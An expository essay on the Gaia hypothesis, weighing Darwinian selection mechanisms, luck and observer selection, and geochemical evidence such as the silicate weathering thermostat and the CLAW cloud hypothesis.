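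Clades cannot reproduce, because any descendants would be more of the same clade. They can only last or die out. A clade is more likely to last if it has many species with different ways of life spread over many places, which are properties no single species has. Doolittle also includes cooperation among species, such as swapping genes and recycling one another's wastes. He concludes that global feedbacks could be adaptations, and that keeping the planet fit for life could be their function, just as carrying oxygen is a function of the heart and blood vessels. He claims only to have shown that this is "not impossible in theory".

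Doolittle's later defence uses an analogy with a chemostat, a vessel in which biologists keep a steady number of growing cells. Given long enough, the descendants of one cell, known as a clone, replace all the others. Suppose a mutation makes a cell's offspring vary in the temperature they prefer. At a constant temperature this is a handicap, because some of the offspring cannot grow. If the temperature fluctuates, however, a varied clone outlasts a uniform one. He takes this as a case of selection for a property that only the clone has.

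The main trouble with applying this to Gaia, as Hermida and Okasha point out, is that LUCA's rivals must have died out very early, while most of what Gaia is supposed to explain came later. On the dates Lenton uses, LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago and photosynthesis that releases oxygen began about 3 billion years ago, so the extinction of LUCA's early rivals cannot have selected for a feedback that involves oxygen. Doolittle replies that clades within the surviving clade are still competing to be the ancestors of all future life. Hermida and Okasha see little reason to expect a single winner. If one did emerge, the loss of variety would make the biosphere less resilient.

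Kirchner's argument about shared benefits is also a problem for clade selection, although neither side raises it here. Rival clades on one planet share an atmosphere, so a clade that steadies the climate steadies it for its rivals too, and the steady climate can't be the reason it outlasts them. Competition among clades might favour variety and wide dispersal, but it is not obvious how it could favour global regulation.

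### "The song, not the singer"

Doolittle's other candidate for selection is the chemical cycle, an idea he calls "it's the song, not the singer". Some microbes turn nitrogen gas into ammonium, others turn ammonium into nitrate, and others turn nitrate back into nitrogen gas. Each group lives on what another group discards. If one species disappears, its food accumulates, and another species with the right genes moves in. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* dates the modern nitrogen cycle to about 2.7 billion years ago, and the species that run it have changed greatly since then.

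The proposal avoids a difficulty with treating whole ecosystems as units of selection, which is that a new ecosystem need not resemble any particular older one in the way a child resembles its parents. A new pond, for example, collects its microbes from many older ponds. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith calls this having "too many parents". The difficulty does not arise for a cycle, which does not need parents as long as it keeps recurring.

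Doolittle borrows his framework from the philosopher David Hull, who separated replicators, the things that get copied, from interactors, the things whose success or failure determines which replicators get copied. Ordinarily the replicators are genes and the interactors are organisms. Doolittle argues that a cycle can also be an interactor. As long as it runs, it supports organisms that can perform one of its steps, so there are more copies of the genes for those steps than there would be without it.

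This version seems to provide a population, since there are several cycles. But it is hard to say where one cycle stops and the next begins, or whether two cycles are rivals or partners. To explain Gaia, Doolittle also needs all the cycles to form one larger unit, and Hermida and Okasha observe that this unit is again the only one of its kind.

Boyle has tried to make the idea testable. He proposes that a separate unit must consist of one pathway for recycling a nutrient, along with the genes that drive it, and must have its own climatic or chemical effect that influences how long it lasts. When two pathways compete, one may take over if it irreversibly changes the environment in a way that harms the other. Boyle thinks this happened after oxygen built up in the air, when cycles that depended on low oxygen gave way to versions that could run with plenty. In his simulations, the internal make-up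 of the cycles varies together with their effects on the environment, which would be the sign of selection among them.

This may well be selection, but Boyle concedes that it has no clear connection with keeping the planet habitable for life as a whole. The winning cycle maintains the conditions that suit the organisms running it. Oxygen did this at the expense of much of the life that was there before.

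The best case for selection among ecosystems comes from a version of the Flask model in which many flasks exchange a little of their contents. A microbe's effect on the shared temperature makes no difference to selection within its flask. But a community that happens to improve its flask grows denser, sends out more migrants and spreads into neighbouring flasks. When Hywel Williams and Lenton abruptly disturbed the environment, the microbes' average effect on it shifted to oppose the disturbance. Regulation was best when the flasks mixed at an intermediate rate.

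That last result also limits what the mechanism can explain. With thorough mixing there is in effect one flask, so communities no longer have separate environments to improve. The mechanism might explain regulation of conditions that differ from place to place. Lenton explains the regulation of gases that spread through the whole atmosphere by feedback on growth, which involves no selection.

### Resets without memory

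In 2018 Lenton and others described a process they called sequential selection, which needs only one planet. A single system passes through a series of states, and the stable ones last longest. The idea was inspired by the homeostat, a machine that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby demonstrated in the 1940s. Whenever a variable left its permitted range, the machine rewired itself at random until it found a stable arrangement.

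Under this proposal, evolution on a living planet produces an organism with a large effect on the environment. If the effect helps life, life spreads until its effects on the environment begin to limit it, and the planet stays in that state. If the effect is bad enough, the environment deteriorates until most life dies, including most of the organisms responsible. The survivors then spread, and the planet settles into a new state, which may be better or worse. Because good states last much longer than bad ones, the planet is in a good state most of the time.

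Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, reduced this to a game with a ten-sided die. The number rolled is also the number of steps the die stays on the table before the next roll. A 1 lasts one step and a 10 lasts ten. The average roll is 5.5. But someone who walks in at a random moment is ten times as likely to find a given 10 showing as a given 1, so the average they see is

(1² + 2² + … + 10²) / (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 385 / 55 = 7.

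Rolling a 10 does not change the die, and the next roll is as likely to be a 1 as before. Arthur and Nicholson conclude that sequential selection in this form, like selection by survival, produces only a sampling effect. A planet seen at a random time will probably look stable even if life has no tendency to stabilise it.

### Resets with memory

The same paper then gives the die a memory. It starts with one face and gains another whenever it shows its highest number. The average number showing at step t is now about (2∛(6t) + 1)/3, which is about 12 after 1,000 steps and 122 after a million. The states do get better, but more and more slowly, because each good roll delays the next one.

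Whether a planet resembles this die depends on whether good periods have lasting effects. Arthur and Nicholson argue that they do, because a collapse can kill most organisms without killing most species. Long stable periods give new species time to evolve, so life is more diverse when the next collapse comes. Some organisms survive in places where the climate stays mild. Others lie dormant, and biologists have revived microbes thousands to millions of years old from amber, sediment and ice. Genes can also outlive the species they came from by passing into others.

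The die gains faces because its rules require it. To test whether diversity itself can produce the effect, Arthur and Nicholson (2022), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, used the Tangled Nature model, a simulation of many species that evolve together. Each species has a genome of 20 binary digits, which allows about a million possible species. Random numbers fix how much each species directly helps or harms each of the others, and whether its presence raises or lowers the number of individuals the environment can support. Individuals reproduce more often if the species around them are helpful, and they die at random.

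They ran three experiments, each with 1,000 runs of up to 100,000 generations. The first two had no mutation and began with 500 individuals divided among a varying number of species. In the first, extinct systems stayed extinct. The average population of the survivors rose over time, but only because small populations had died out. In the second, a system that went extinct restarted with a new random set of species and no memory of its earlier run. Most poor systems died within a few thousand generations, so restarts soon became rare. In both experiments, systems that started with more species ended with larger populations, which suggested how a memory of earlier runs might help.

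The third experiment began with 500 individuals of a single species and allowed mutation. Each system settled into a core of a few abundant species that helped one another, surrounded by a cloud of rare ones. Occasionally a mutant did so well among the existing species that it multiplied and destroyed the core, and a new core formed from whatever was left. On average over the 1,000 runs, population and diversity rose at a slowing rate, and these collapses became less frequent. Most of the systems survived to the end.

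A large population protects its core because crowding makes it harder for a newcomer to grow. With the settings Arthur and Nicholson used, a mutant in a population of 500 can multiply rapidly only if the net help it receives from other species exceeds about 50 in the model's units. In a population of 1,000 it needs about 104, which few mutants receive. After an upheaval, the core that grows fastest takes over, and the more species there are, the better that core is likely to be.

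Arthur and Nicholson call this an entropic hierarchy, and Lenton calls it Entropic Gaia. They picture a particle bouncing at random through a row of connected boxes, each larger than the last. The particle takes much longer to leave a large box than a small one, so it drifts towards the large boxes although nothing pushes it there. The large boxes stand for states of the planet that many combinations of organisms could produce. Entropy here measures the number of such combinations, unlike the physical entropy that Lovelock and Margulis used to describe the atmosphere in 1974.

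Throughout the third experiment, the species that lasted tended to improve the environment for one another, but this benefit did not visibly increase with time. That result fits the name Gaia less well than the others. The amount and variety of life did increase. The model's environment is also very simple. It sets how many individuals can live, and has no separate temperature or chemistry that could become unsuitable for life.

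Boyle has two objections to the ratchet. The first is that it needs an explanation of why no reset kills everything, since the chance of surviving them all falls with each one. If life has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each reset, it has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves with each reset, the chance of surviving ten is 81 per cent, and it hardly falls after that. So a ratchet would help a lot if it began working early, but it cannot explain how life got through the first few resets. Boyle also doubts that greater diversity generally produces greater stability, a claim ecologists have disputed for decades. It does in the Tangled Nature model, but the simulation can't show whether real ecosystems share the features that produce this result.

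Lenton proposes a test on planets around other stars. As a star brightens, the zone in which a lifeless planet could have liquid water moves outwards. If living planets tend to become more stable, astronomers should find many of them near the hot inner edge of the zone, and some even closer to the star, where only life could be keeping them cool. If there is no such tendency, most biospheres die young and the ones astronomers detect should be spread evenly across the zone. A slow origin of life would also concentrate living planets near the inner edge, but not beyond it. Astronomers have not yet found any living planets around other stars.

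### What Hermida and Okasha grant and deny

Hermida and Okasha, Doolittle, Lenton and Boyle all wrote for a 2025 journal issue on *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*. Hermida and Okasha make the most careful case against a Darwinian Gaia, partly because they concede so much to its supporters.

Hermida and Okasha do not argue that being a by-product prevents a feedback from having a function, because a by-product at one level can acquire a function at a higher one. Suppose that in some species selection favours individuals who move away from their birthplace, perhaps because this avoids inbreeding. As a by-product, the species occupies a wider range. If species with wide ranges are less likely to go extinct, wide ranges become more common among species because of that advantage. Hermida and Okasha would call protection from extinction a function of the wide range.

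Selection among species is a separate process only if selection among individuals doesn't already explain why species with a trait last longer. Grey squirrels may drive red squirrels extinct because each grey squirrel is the better forager. Competition between individuals would then fully explain why the grey species outlasts the red one. Sexual reproduction may be different. If species that abandon sex die out because they lack the variation to cope with change, selection among individuals does not explain why sexual species last longer.

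Hermida and Okasha also grant that selection can maintain a trait it did not originate, occur without competition, and act on things that never reproduce. They insist only that it requires a population whose members vary.

Their reason rests on the idea that natural selection explains why a population has these members and not different ones. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which every child in a school class is good at music. Perhaps each child had years of lessons, which explains why that child is musical rather than unmusical. Or perhaps the school admits only children who pass a music exam. Like natural selection, the exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, but it did not make any of them musical.

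This still holds if only one member is left. Selection can explain why the last dodo was flightless, in the sense that the population might have consisted of some other bird that could fly. Sequential selection instead explains how the Earth's biosphere came to have its present feedbacks when the same biosphere might have had others. Like the music lessons, it explains how one individual changed. In Hermida and Okasha's view, the system moves to another state after a reset, but nothing selects that state from among rivals.

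Hermida and Okasha also see a problem of evidence. Biologists call it drift when chance alone makes a trait common or rare, and in a large population they can tell drift from selection. Suppose a fragile planet acquires the feedback that cuts its risk from 50 per cent to 10, and its life survives the next period. If the feedback never does harm, life would have survived without it in five out of nine such cases. An observer with 1,000 planets of each kind could see that the feedback works, because life would survive on about 900 with it and 500 without, but an observer with one planet would see only that life survived. Hermida and Okasha compare this to a coin that may be biased towards heads. If it is tossed once and lands heads, nobody can say whether the bias or chance was responsible. They call the hypothesis "empirically inscrutable" as far as it rests on sequential selection.

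If there were many biospheres across the universe, they would form a population on which selection could act, and Hermida herself has proposed selection of that kind. This would explain why long-lived biospheres are common among those that remain, but not how the Earth's became long-lived.

### Whether it matters if the process is Darwinian

The coin comparison fits selection by survival better than sequential selection, because a planet that passes through many states provides many tosses. Lenton suggests looking at the sizes and dates of the upheavals that life caused. If there is no tendency towards stability, their distribution should stay the same over time, and if there is a ratchet, they should become rarer. Such a trend could show that one planet had grown more stable, but scientists would have to study the feedbacks directly to find out which one was responsible.

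Lenton largely agrees with the critics on the conceptual point. He writes that a single Gaia cannot, by definition, evolve by natural selection as a whole system, so any selection must take place among its parts, such as cycles, ecosystems and organisms. In his loose account, this selection requires variation, differences in how the variants fare, and some continuity over time, but not reproduction. He doesn't mind whether anyone calls that natural selection, but Doolittle wants the definition to include persistence. Doolittle also argues that the species and genes that make up Gaia certainly have populations of rivals, although Gaia itself may have none now.

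Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, think that Doolittle is answering the wrong question. Both support Gaia, and Arthur has his own mechanism to defend. They argue that a theory of Gaia must be consistent with natural selection, as it must be with gravity, but that natural selection does not have to explain Gaia. They complain that Doolittle's recent book barely covers the environment, which is half of Gaia, and ignores decades of simulations in favour of verbal models. They doubt that redefining Darwinism to fit Gaia will win over biologists who rejected the hypothesis.

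They are right that a process can stabilise a climate whether or not anyone calls it natural selection. But the label mattered because Lovelock and Margulis had written of homeostasis "by and for the biosphere", and in biology "for" is shorthand for a history of selection. Someone who stops calling the process natural selection can still argue that it regulates the climate, but needs another justification for saying that it does so "for" the biosphere.

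In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur treats natural selection as one example of a broader process that needs neither a population nor reproduction. A system undergoes this process if its features vary at random, if some of its states last longer than others, and if each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it. The last condition gives the process a memory. Arthur counts any feature that makes a state last longer as an adaptation, which is a looser use of the word than Hermida and Okasha's.

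To show how much memory matters, Arthur takes a combination lock with 23 wheels, each carrying the 26 letters of the alphabet, and one guess per second. If every guess starts from scratch, finding the right phrase takes about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it is right, it takes about ten minutes, even when the wheels have to come right in order. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, so improvements can accumulate without a reproducing population. Sorting a fixed set of planets does not meet Arthur's own conditions for this, though, and sequential selection meets them only if enough survives from one state to the next. If the wheels slip too often after coming right, the search is as hopeless as guessing from scratch.

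The lock's wheels also stop at the right letters, whereas a planet can stay in any state that is hard to leave, whether or not that state favours life. Under a bright star, for example, Daisyworld stays hot and lifeless until the star has dimmed a long way. Selection for persistence leads to a flourishing planet only if flourishing states are the ones that last, and so far the evidence that they are comes mostly from simulations.

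## The view that Earth stayed habitable by luck

The Earth may have stayed fit for life by luck, without any of the mechanisms proposed in the explanations based on daisies, opposed pulls and repeated resets. Given enough planets, some will keep a mild climate for billions of years by chance, and only on those planets could beings evolve that wonder why.

Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, describes the reasoning that has led most Earth scientists to leave chance out of their explanations of Earth's habitability. The air, oceans, soils and living things hold little carbon compared with the amount that passes through them over geological time. If carbon losses exceeded gains by a sustained 25 per cent, the oceans would freeze within a few million years, and the opposite imbalance would boil them away within tens of millions. Yet Earth has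 stayed habitable for three or four billion years, so most Earth scientists infer that strong negative feedbacks counteracted such imbalances throughout.

A defender of luck can argue that, with enough planets, some would stay habitable without regulation. If an unregulated planet has a 95 per cent chance of staying habitable through each ten-million-year period, its chance of lasting three billion years, or 300 periods, is 0.95³⁰⁰, about one in five million. But *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias* (Cowing, 2025) puts the number of wet, rocky, Earth-like planets in our galaxy's habitable zones at tens of billions. If life began on ten billion of them, about 2,000 would still be habitable after three billion years. Observers who evolved on one of those 2,000 would find an unbroken record of habitability and might well mistake it for evidence of regulation.

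The answer depends heavily on the assumed chance of surviving each period. If that chance is 90 per cent, a planet's chance of lasting falls to about 2 in 10¹⁴, and the chance that even one of the ten billion planets survived is only about 1 in 5,000. A defender of luck would then have to count planets in other galaxies too. Nobody knows the right figure, and assuming a bigger universe can always make up for worse odds.

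Surviving by luck also doesn't make a planet safer. An unregulated planet that has lasted three billion years is as likely to become uninhabitable in the next ten million years as it was in its first ten million.

### What survival tells the survivors

The reasoning about the 2,000 planets relies on observer selection, the fact that observers can find themselves only where conditions allowed them to exist. Andrew Watson, Lovelock's co-author on Daisyworld, applied it to Gaia in 2004. Earth's long stability can't show that living planets generally regulate themselves, because nobody could have evolved on a planet whose stability had failed. Tyrrell remarks in *The Role of Chance in Earth Staying Habitable* that astronomers accept arguments of this kind but Earth scientists almost never mention them.

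Suppose that life lasts with probability 0.9 if planets regulate themselves and 0.001 if they don't. An outsider picks one planet at random and finds that its life has lasted. This is 900 times as probable if planets regulate themselves, so the outsider should multiply the odds of regulation by 900. If they first thought regulation had a 1 in 100 chance of being true, they should now think it about 90 per cent likely.

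The planet's inhabitants did not pick it at random. Any inhabitants would find that life had lasted on their planet, whether or not planets regulate themselves. Because that observation has a probability of 1 either way, they should still give regulation a probability of 1 in 100.

This depends on what philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the rival self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who might have existed, so a theory becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Suppose life begins on a million planets and would last on 900,000 of them with regulation and 1,000 without. If each surviving planet has the same number of observers, the self-indication assumption restores the factor of 900,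 and the inhabitants should agree with the outsider.

Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Self-indication favours a theory on which the universe holds ten billion civilisations over one on which it holds ten by a billion to one, before any astronomical evidence is considered. Self-sampling avoids this, but makes the inhabitants' evidence depend on how many planets there are. If life began on only one planet, there would probably be no observers anywhere without regulation, so their existence would be evidence for regulation.

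| Planets on which life begins | Chance that it lasts on at least one, if none is regulated | Inhabitants' evidence for regulation, with self-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 900 to 1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% | 1 to 1 |

The luck view therefore needs a large population of living planets, and nobody knows whether there is one.

If some planets regulate themselves and others don't, inhabitants can use their survival to judge which kind they probably live on. Suppose that 10,000 of a million planets are regulated, and that life lasts on 9,000 of those and on 990 of the others. About nine in ten inhabited planets are then regulated, so with no other information, inhabitants should bet that theirs is too, whichever assumption about observers they accept. Luck becomes the better bet only if fewer than about 1 planet in 900 is regulated.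 Under the self-sampling assumption, though, inhabitants can't infer from their survival how common regulated planets are.

### A hundred thousand random planets

Tyrrell simulated a mixed population of planets to see how much their fates depended on their feedbacks. His planets have a single variable, temperature, which changes at the rate

dT/dt = f(T) + φt

Here f(T) is how fast the planet's own feedbacks warm or cool it at temperature T, φ sets the strength of a slow forcing, such as that from a brightening star, and t is the time since life began. Tyrrell made each planet by spacing between 2 and 20 points evenly from −10 to 60 °C, the limits he set for life. He gave each point a random rate of warming or cooling, typically up to 100 °C per thousand years, and joined the points with straight lines. As in Dyke and Weaver's model, temperatures are stable where the line passes from warming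 to cooling as temperature rises. The procedure is not biased for or against producing these stable temperatures.

Each run began at a random temperature and lasted for three billion years or until the temperature left the habitable range. Random shocks represented events such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. On average there were 12,000 shocks of around 2 °C, 220 of around 8 °C, and two or three of around 32 °C.

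In a preliminary test, Tyrrell simulated a few planets 1,000 times each with mild shocks and no slow forcing. A planet with no feedbacks failed every time because nothing brought its temperature back after each shock. A planet designed to return to the middle of the range from any temperature succeeded every time.

He then simulated each of 100,000 random planets 100 times, with a new starting temperature and new shocks in every run. About 1.45 per cent of the ten million runs stayed habitable for the full three billion years. Of the 100,000 planets, 8,710 stayed habitable at least once, and only one did so in all 100 runs. In a sample of 200 planets, 15 succeeded at least once, and the best of them succeeded 60 times.

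If chance alone had decided the outcome, every planet would have had the same 1.45 per cent chance in each run, and about 77,000 of them would have succeeded at least once. If feedbacks alone had decided it, about 1,450 planets would have succeeded every time and the rest would never have done so. The actual result lies between these. When Tyrrell ran the planets again, those that had stayed habitable once had, on average, a 39 per cent chance of doing so again. He concludes that chance and feedback both matter, and that the Earth's long habitability was probably not inevitable.

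Before any run, a random planet in Tyrrell's population has a 1.45 per cent chance of success. One success raises the estimate about 27 times, to 39 per cent, because planets with good feedbacks supply most of the survivors. Arthur and Nicholson's ten-sided die shows a similar sampling effect. The inhabitants of a surviving planet should therefore think that their planet is much better than average at staying habitable, and that they were also lucky.

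Tyrrell varied his assumptions in 37 ways, and the result always fell between the two extremes. But almost any simulation in which both the planets and the shocks vary will do the same. Judging how lucky Earth was would require trusting figures like the 39 per cent, and Tyrrell reports that success rates differed greatly between versions. He also acknowledges that real planets may be biased towards stability, since every planet radiates more heat as it warms, or away from it, since ice and water vapour amplify changes in temperature. The University of Southampton announced the study in 2020 under the title *Chance played a major role in keeping Earth fit for life*, which went further than Tyrrell's own title, where chance plays only "a role". In Eos, Noah Planavsky of Yale called the study "paradigm-shifting", while another researcher, Waltham, was more reserved.

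The simulation doesn't test the Gaia hypothesis directly, because it contains no organisms. The function f(T) combines everything that warms or cools a planet, so stabilizing feedbacks could come from life, rocks or clouds.

### Luck at the start and luck in between

In 2016 Chopra and Lineweaver proposed in *The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* that life needs luck mainly in a planet's first billion years or so. They think that life may begin on many wet, rocky planets, but that young planets have violent climates. Asteroids strike them, and their water can escape to space or freeze, with positive feedback amplifying either change. Venus has lost nearly all its water, and Mars has lost about 85 per cent of its original water.

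Many Earth scientists would expect the weathering of rock to steady the climate even without life, because rock weathers faster on a warmer planet and removes more carbon dioxide from the air. Chopra and Lineweaver reply that this needs rock exposed to the air, and the young Earth had little. In one model they cite, dry land covered only 2 to 3 per cent of the surface as late as 2.5 billion years ago. Clouds might have helped, but high clouds warm a planet while low ones cool it. In a 1979 estimate that left out weathering, a planet could stay habitable only between 0.95 and 1.01 times the Earth's distance from the sun. Later estimates that included weathering put the outer limit at 1.5 to 1.7 times that distance.

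If Chopra and Lineweaver are right, most planets on which life begins soon lose it. Life lasts only where organisms happen to evolve effects on greenhouse gases or albedo that steady the climate early enough. Chopra and Lineweaver call this the Gaian bottleneck. Regulation by life then keeps the few planets that get through it habitable until their star grows too bright. Dawkins had written that a planetary Gaia would require a universe full of dead planets, and they accept this as a prediction. The ExoGaia simulations also explored the bottleneck idea.

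It is less clear why any planet gets through the bottleneck. Chopra and Lineweaver write that early life comes under strong selection pressure to regulate its environment, but Kirchner's argument applies here too, since all the organisms share the danger. Chopra and Lineweaver also draw on a better explanation from the biologists Free and Barton, in which stability comes from by-products of traits that evolved for other reasons. But Free and Barton thought that a planet with suitable starting conditions would probably acquire a stabilising biosphere, whereas the bottleneck hypothesis requires that this seldom happens in time.

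Richard Betts, a climate scientist, proposed that the luck operated over a longer period. According to Resilience, he was the first to suggest sequential selection, in the early 2000s. He and Lenton later developed it under the name "lucky Gaia". Lenton, Daines and colleagues suggest in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* that a reset might kill almost everything, for example by freezing nearly the whole planet and leaving life only around hot springs.

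Suppose that each new arrangement of life and climate has one chance in five of being stable, that every unstable one ends in a reset, and that one reset in ten kills everything. If p is the chance that the planet eventually reaches a stable state with life, then

p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × p

which gives p = 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71 per cent. With no second chances it would be 20 per cent. If half the resets were fatal, it would be 33 per cent.

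Boyle asks why no reset killed everything on Earth. One answer is observer selection, since nobody would be left to ask the question on a planet where a reset did. This could explain why the Earth's life survived past resets, but it gives no reason to expect that life on most planets survives them or that the Earth's would survive another.

### How to tell luck from regulation

Observer selection makes evidence uninformative only when it concerns conditions that observers needed in order to exist. Suppose a large eruption warms a planet by 3 degrees without endangering life. Inhabitants could have evolved whether or not the temperature came back down, so if it did, the recovery is evidence they were not bound to find.

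Without a regulator, a planet's temperature after a moderate shock should be about as likely to drift further away as to return. If the planet had 20 such shocks, far enough apart to be independent, the chance of its returning after every one would be 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A regulated planet would return each time, and faster recovery would indicate stronger regulation. But the recoveries would not show whether organisms were the regulator, because rocks can also remove carbon dioxide.

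Long-term trends are harder to interpret. Lenton and colleagues note that oxygen had to rise to near its present level before an animal could support a brain that uses about 20 watts. Any planet with observers like us will therefore have a history of rising oxygen, even if oxygen does not tend to rise in biospheres generally.

Observer selection can even predict the timing of events. The physicist Brandon Carter supposed that observers can evolve only after several steps, each so improbable that it would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where they all happen in time, the steps tend to be spread roughly evenly over the habitable period, even if some are much less probable than others. Lenton treats this as the null model for Earth's history, with about four such steps. A few widely spaced advances in the history of life would therefore not be evidence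 against luck.

Our existence doesn't depend on other planets having stayed habitable, so observer selection does not undermine what astronomers learn from studying them. But astronomers need to count dead planets as well as living ones, because a survey of only living planets would leave out those where life died out.

The ages of living planets would be especially informative because they would show whether planets keep losing life as they get older. If only luck kept planets habitable, and each had a 5 per cent risk of losing its life every ten million years, the number of living planets would halve every 135 million years. Of those that still had life after two billion years, only about 0.6 per cent would have it a billion years later. With a Gaian bottleneck, most of the planets that lose life would do so early, and nearly all those with life at two billion years would keep it for another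 billion. If planets acquire regulation easily, old living planets should be common. Chopra and Lineweaver expect the air of nearly all old rocky planets to be close to chemical equilibrium, but luck alone would produce that as well, so finding it would not distinguish a bottleneck from luck.

Astronomers can seldom date a planet accurately, so they may have to use Lenton's test instead, which relies on the planet's distance from its star. *A Gaian Habitable Zone* (2023) uses simulations to predict how far life can extend the habitable zone.

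Rocks 3.8 to 4.3 billion years old on Mars or Venus might preserve chemical traces of extinct life. Chopra and Lineweaver predict that extinct microbes will be the most common fossils in the universe. They say that finding living organisms on either planet that originated separately from life on Earth would be evidence against the bottleneck hypothesis. Fossils would be weaker evidence, because it would be hard to tell whether they came from life that arose independently of life on Earth.

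Astronomers will have no rocks to examine from planets around other stars, and through a telescope, a planet where life died out may look the same as one where it never began. The luck and bottleneck hypotheses both predict many planets where life began and failed, so to test either one, astronomers would also need to know how often life begins.

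## What Earth's history shows about regulation by life

Rocks can regulate a climate too, so evidence for Gaia has to show both that the Earth has a regulator and that living things supply or improve it.

In August 1981 Lovelock and Watson presented a model in Hamburg in which life regulates Earth's temperature over the long term by controlling carbon dioxide. Two months later *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* (Walker, Hays and Kasting, 1981) described a thermostat that also works through carbon dioxide but doesn't need life.

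### The weathering thermostat

Volcanoes and the heating of buried rock release carbon dioxide. By the estimate Walker and colleagues used, this would double the carbon in the air and oceans in 400,000 years if nothing removed it. The weathering of rock removes it. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rainwater to make a weak acid, which slowly breaks down silicate minerals, the main ingredients of most rocks. This frees calcium and magnesium, which rivers carry to the sea, where they combine with dissolved carbon to form limestone and similar rocks. For a simple calcium silicate, the overall reaction is

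CaSiO₃ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + SiO₂

Silicates dissolve faster in warm water, and more rain falls on them in a warmer world. In the river measurements that Walker and colleagues cite, wet temperate land yields about 2.4 tonnes of dissolved silica per square kilometre a year, and wet tropical land yields about 4.2 tonnes.

Suppose the sun dims. The Earth cools, so weathering slows and removes less carbon dioxide. Volcanoes keep releasing it at the same rate, so it builds up in the air and traps more heat. The planet warms until weathering again removes carbon dioxide as fast as volcanoes supply it. If the sun brightens, the opposite happens.

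Nothing in this loop moves the temperature toward one that suits organisms. If volcanoes became permanently more active, the loop would stabilise the planet at a higher temperature.

Walker and colleagues put the rate of weathering, W, at

W/W₀ = (P/P₀)^0.3 × e^(ΔT/13.7)

where P is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, ΔT is the change in the Earth's average temperature from today's, and the subscript 0 marks today's values. With carbon dioxide fixed, each degree of warming speeds up weathering by about 7.6 per cent. If volcanic output stays the same, W must return to W₀ in the long run, which gives P/P₀ = e^(−ΔT/4.11). A colder planet must therefore end up with more carbon dioxide.

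With a sun 25 per cent fainter and no change in carbon dioxide, their equations give an Earth about 36 degrees colder. With the thermostat, carbon dioxide rises about eightyfold and the Earth is only 18 degrees colder. The average temperature is still below freezing, and Walker and colleagues said their mechanism could not explain the mild early Earth by itself. They suggested that more active volcanoes, less exposed land and the absence of land plants might have made up the difference.

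For small changes from today's climate, the equations give a g of about −0.4 in the feedback formula, so the thermostat removes a little under a third of a disturbance. These figures are rough because Walker and colleagues took the effect of carbon dioxide on weathering from laboratory experiments at 100 to 200 °C and at least 2 bars of pressure, and assumed that it holds under natural conditions.

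### What plants and microbes do to the thermostat

Roots and decaying matter raise the concentration of carbon dioxide in soil to more than ten times that of the air above, and they release organic acids. The carbon dioxide and acids both speed up weathering, so a planet with living soil can remove its volcanic carbon dioxide at a lower temperature than a bare one could.

If life makes weathering b times as fast at any given temperature and level of carbon dioxide, removing life has the same effect as multiplying volcanic output by b. The equations of Walker and colleagues then give these results for today's sun:

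| Factor b by which life speeds weathering | Warming if life disappeared | Carbon dioxide, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 °C | 4.5 times |
| 4 | 7.8 °C | 15 times |
| 10 | 15 °C | 55 times |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Field estimates of b span nearly a factor of 100, and the Earth has no truly lifeless site to compare with, as Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues (2026) note in *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies*. Walker and colleagues took today's average temperature as 12 °C, so even the bottom row corresponds to a planet at 27 °C, which is hot but habitable.

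Life can cool a planet without making its temperature steadier. If b were the same at all temperatures, life would change the thermostat's setting but would not make it respond more strongly to a change in temperature.

Life makes the response stronger or weaker if b depends on temperature. Suppose, for illustration, that each degree of warming raises b by 5 per cent because plants grow better. The thermostat would then remove about 40 per cent of a small disturbance instead of 29 per cent. If the planet were too warm for its plants, and each degree lowered b by 5 per cent, the thermostat would remove only 11 per cent. If b fell by more than about 7 per cent per degree, weathering would slow down as the planet warmed, and the feedback would become positive. Plants therefore strengthen the thermostat on a planet that is cooler than is best for them and weaken it on one that is too warm. Lenton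 and Lovelock's account of weathering, in which cold limits the organisms that cool the planet, depends on the Earth being cooler than is best for those organisms.

Walker and colleagues acknowledged that plants also complicate their evidence. Weathering is faster in warm, wet places, but those places have more plants too, so part of the temperature effect in the river data may be due to plants. Some of the temperature regulation usually attributed to rock chemistry may therefore be biological.

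### Plankton shells and plankton clouds

Shell-building plankton supply a faster feedback. When the sea absorbs extra carbon dioxide, its supply of carbonate ions falls, and more of the shell material that sinks to the sea floor dissolves. This restores the carbonate and allows the sea to take up more carbon dioxide. The loop acts over roughly 10,000 years and offsets only part of a change. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Presence or absence of stabilizing Earth system feedbacks on different time scales*, point out that it has worked this quickly only since such plankton spread through the open ocean about 200 million years ago. It is an example of stabilisation that life improved as a by-product.

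In 1987 Robert Charlson, Lovelock, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren published a more famous proposal, about clouds, in *Nature*. It became known as the CLAW hypothesis, after their initials. Dimethyl sulphide, the gas that Lovelock had found over the oceans, reacts in the air to form tiny sulphate particles, and water vapour condenses on these into cloud droplets. With more particles, the same amount of water forms more and smaller droplets, and the cloud reflects more sunlight. If warmth and sunlight lead plankton to release more of the gas, clouds brighten and the sea cools, which completes a negative feedback. Charlson and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of particles would roughly cancel the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

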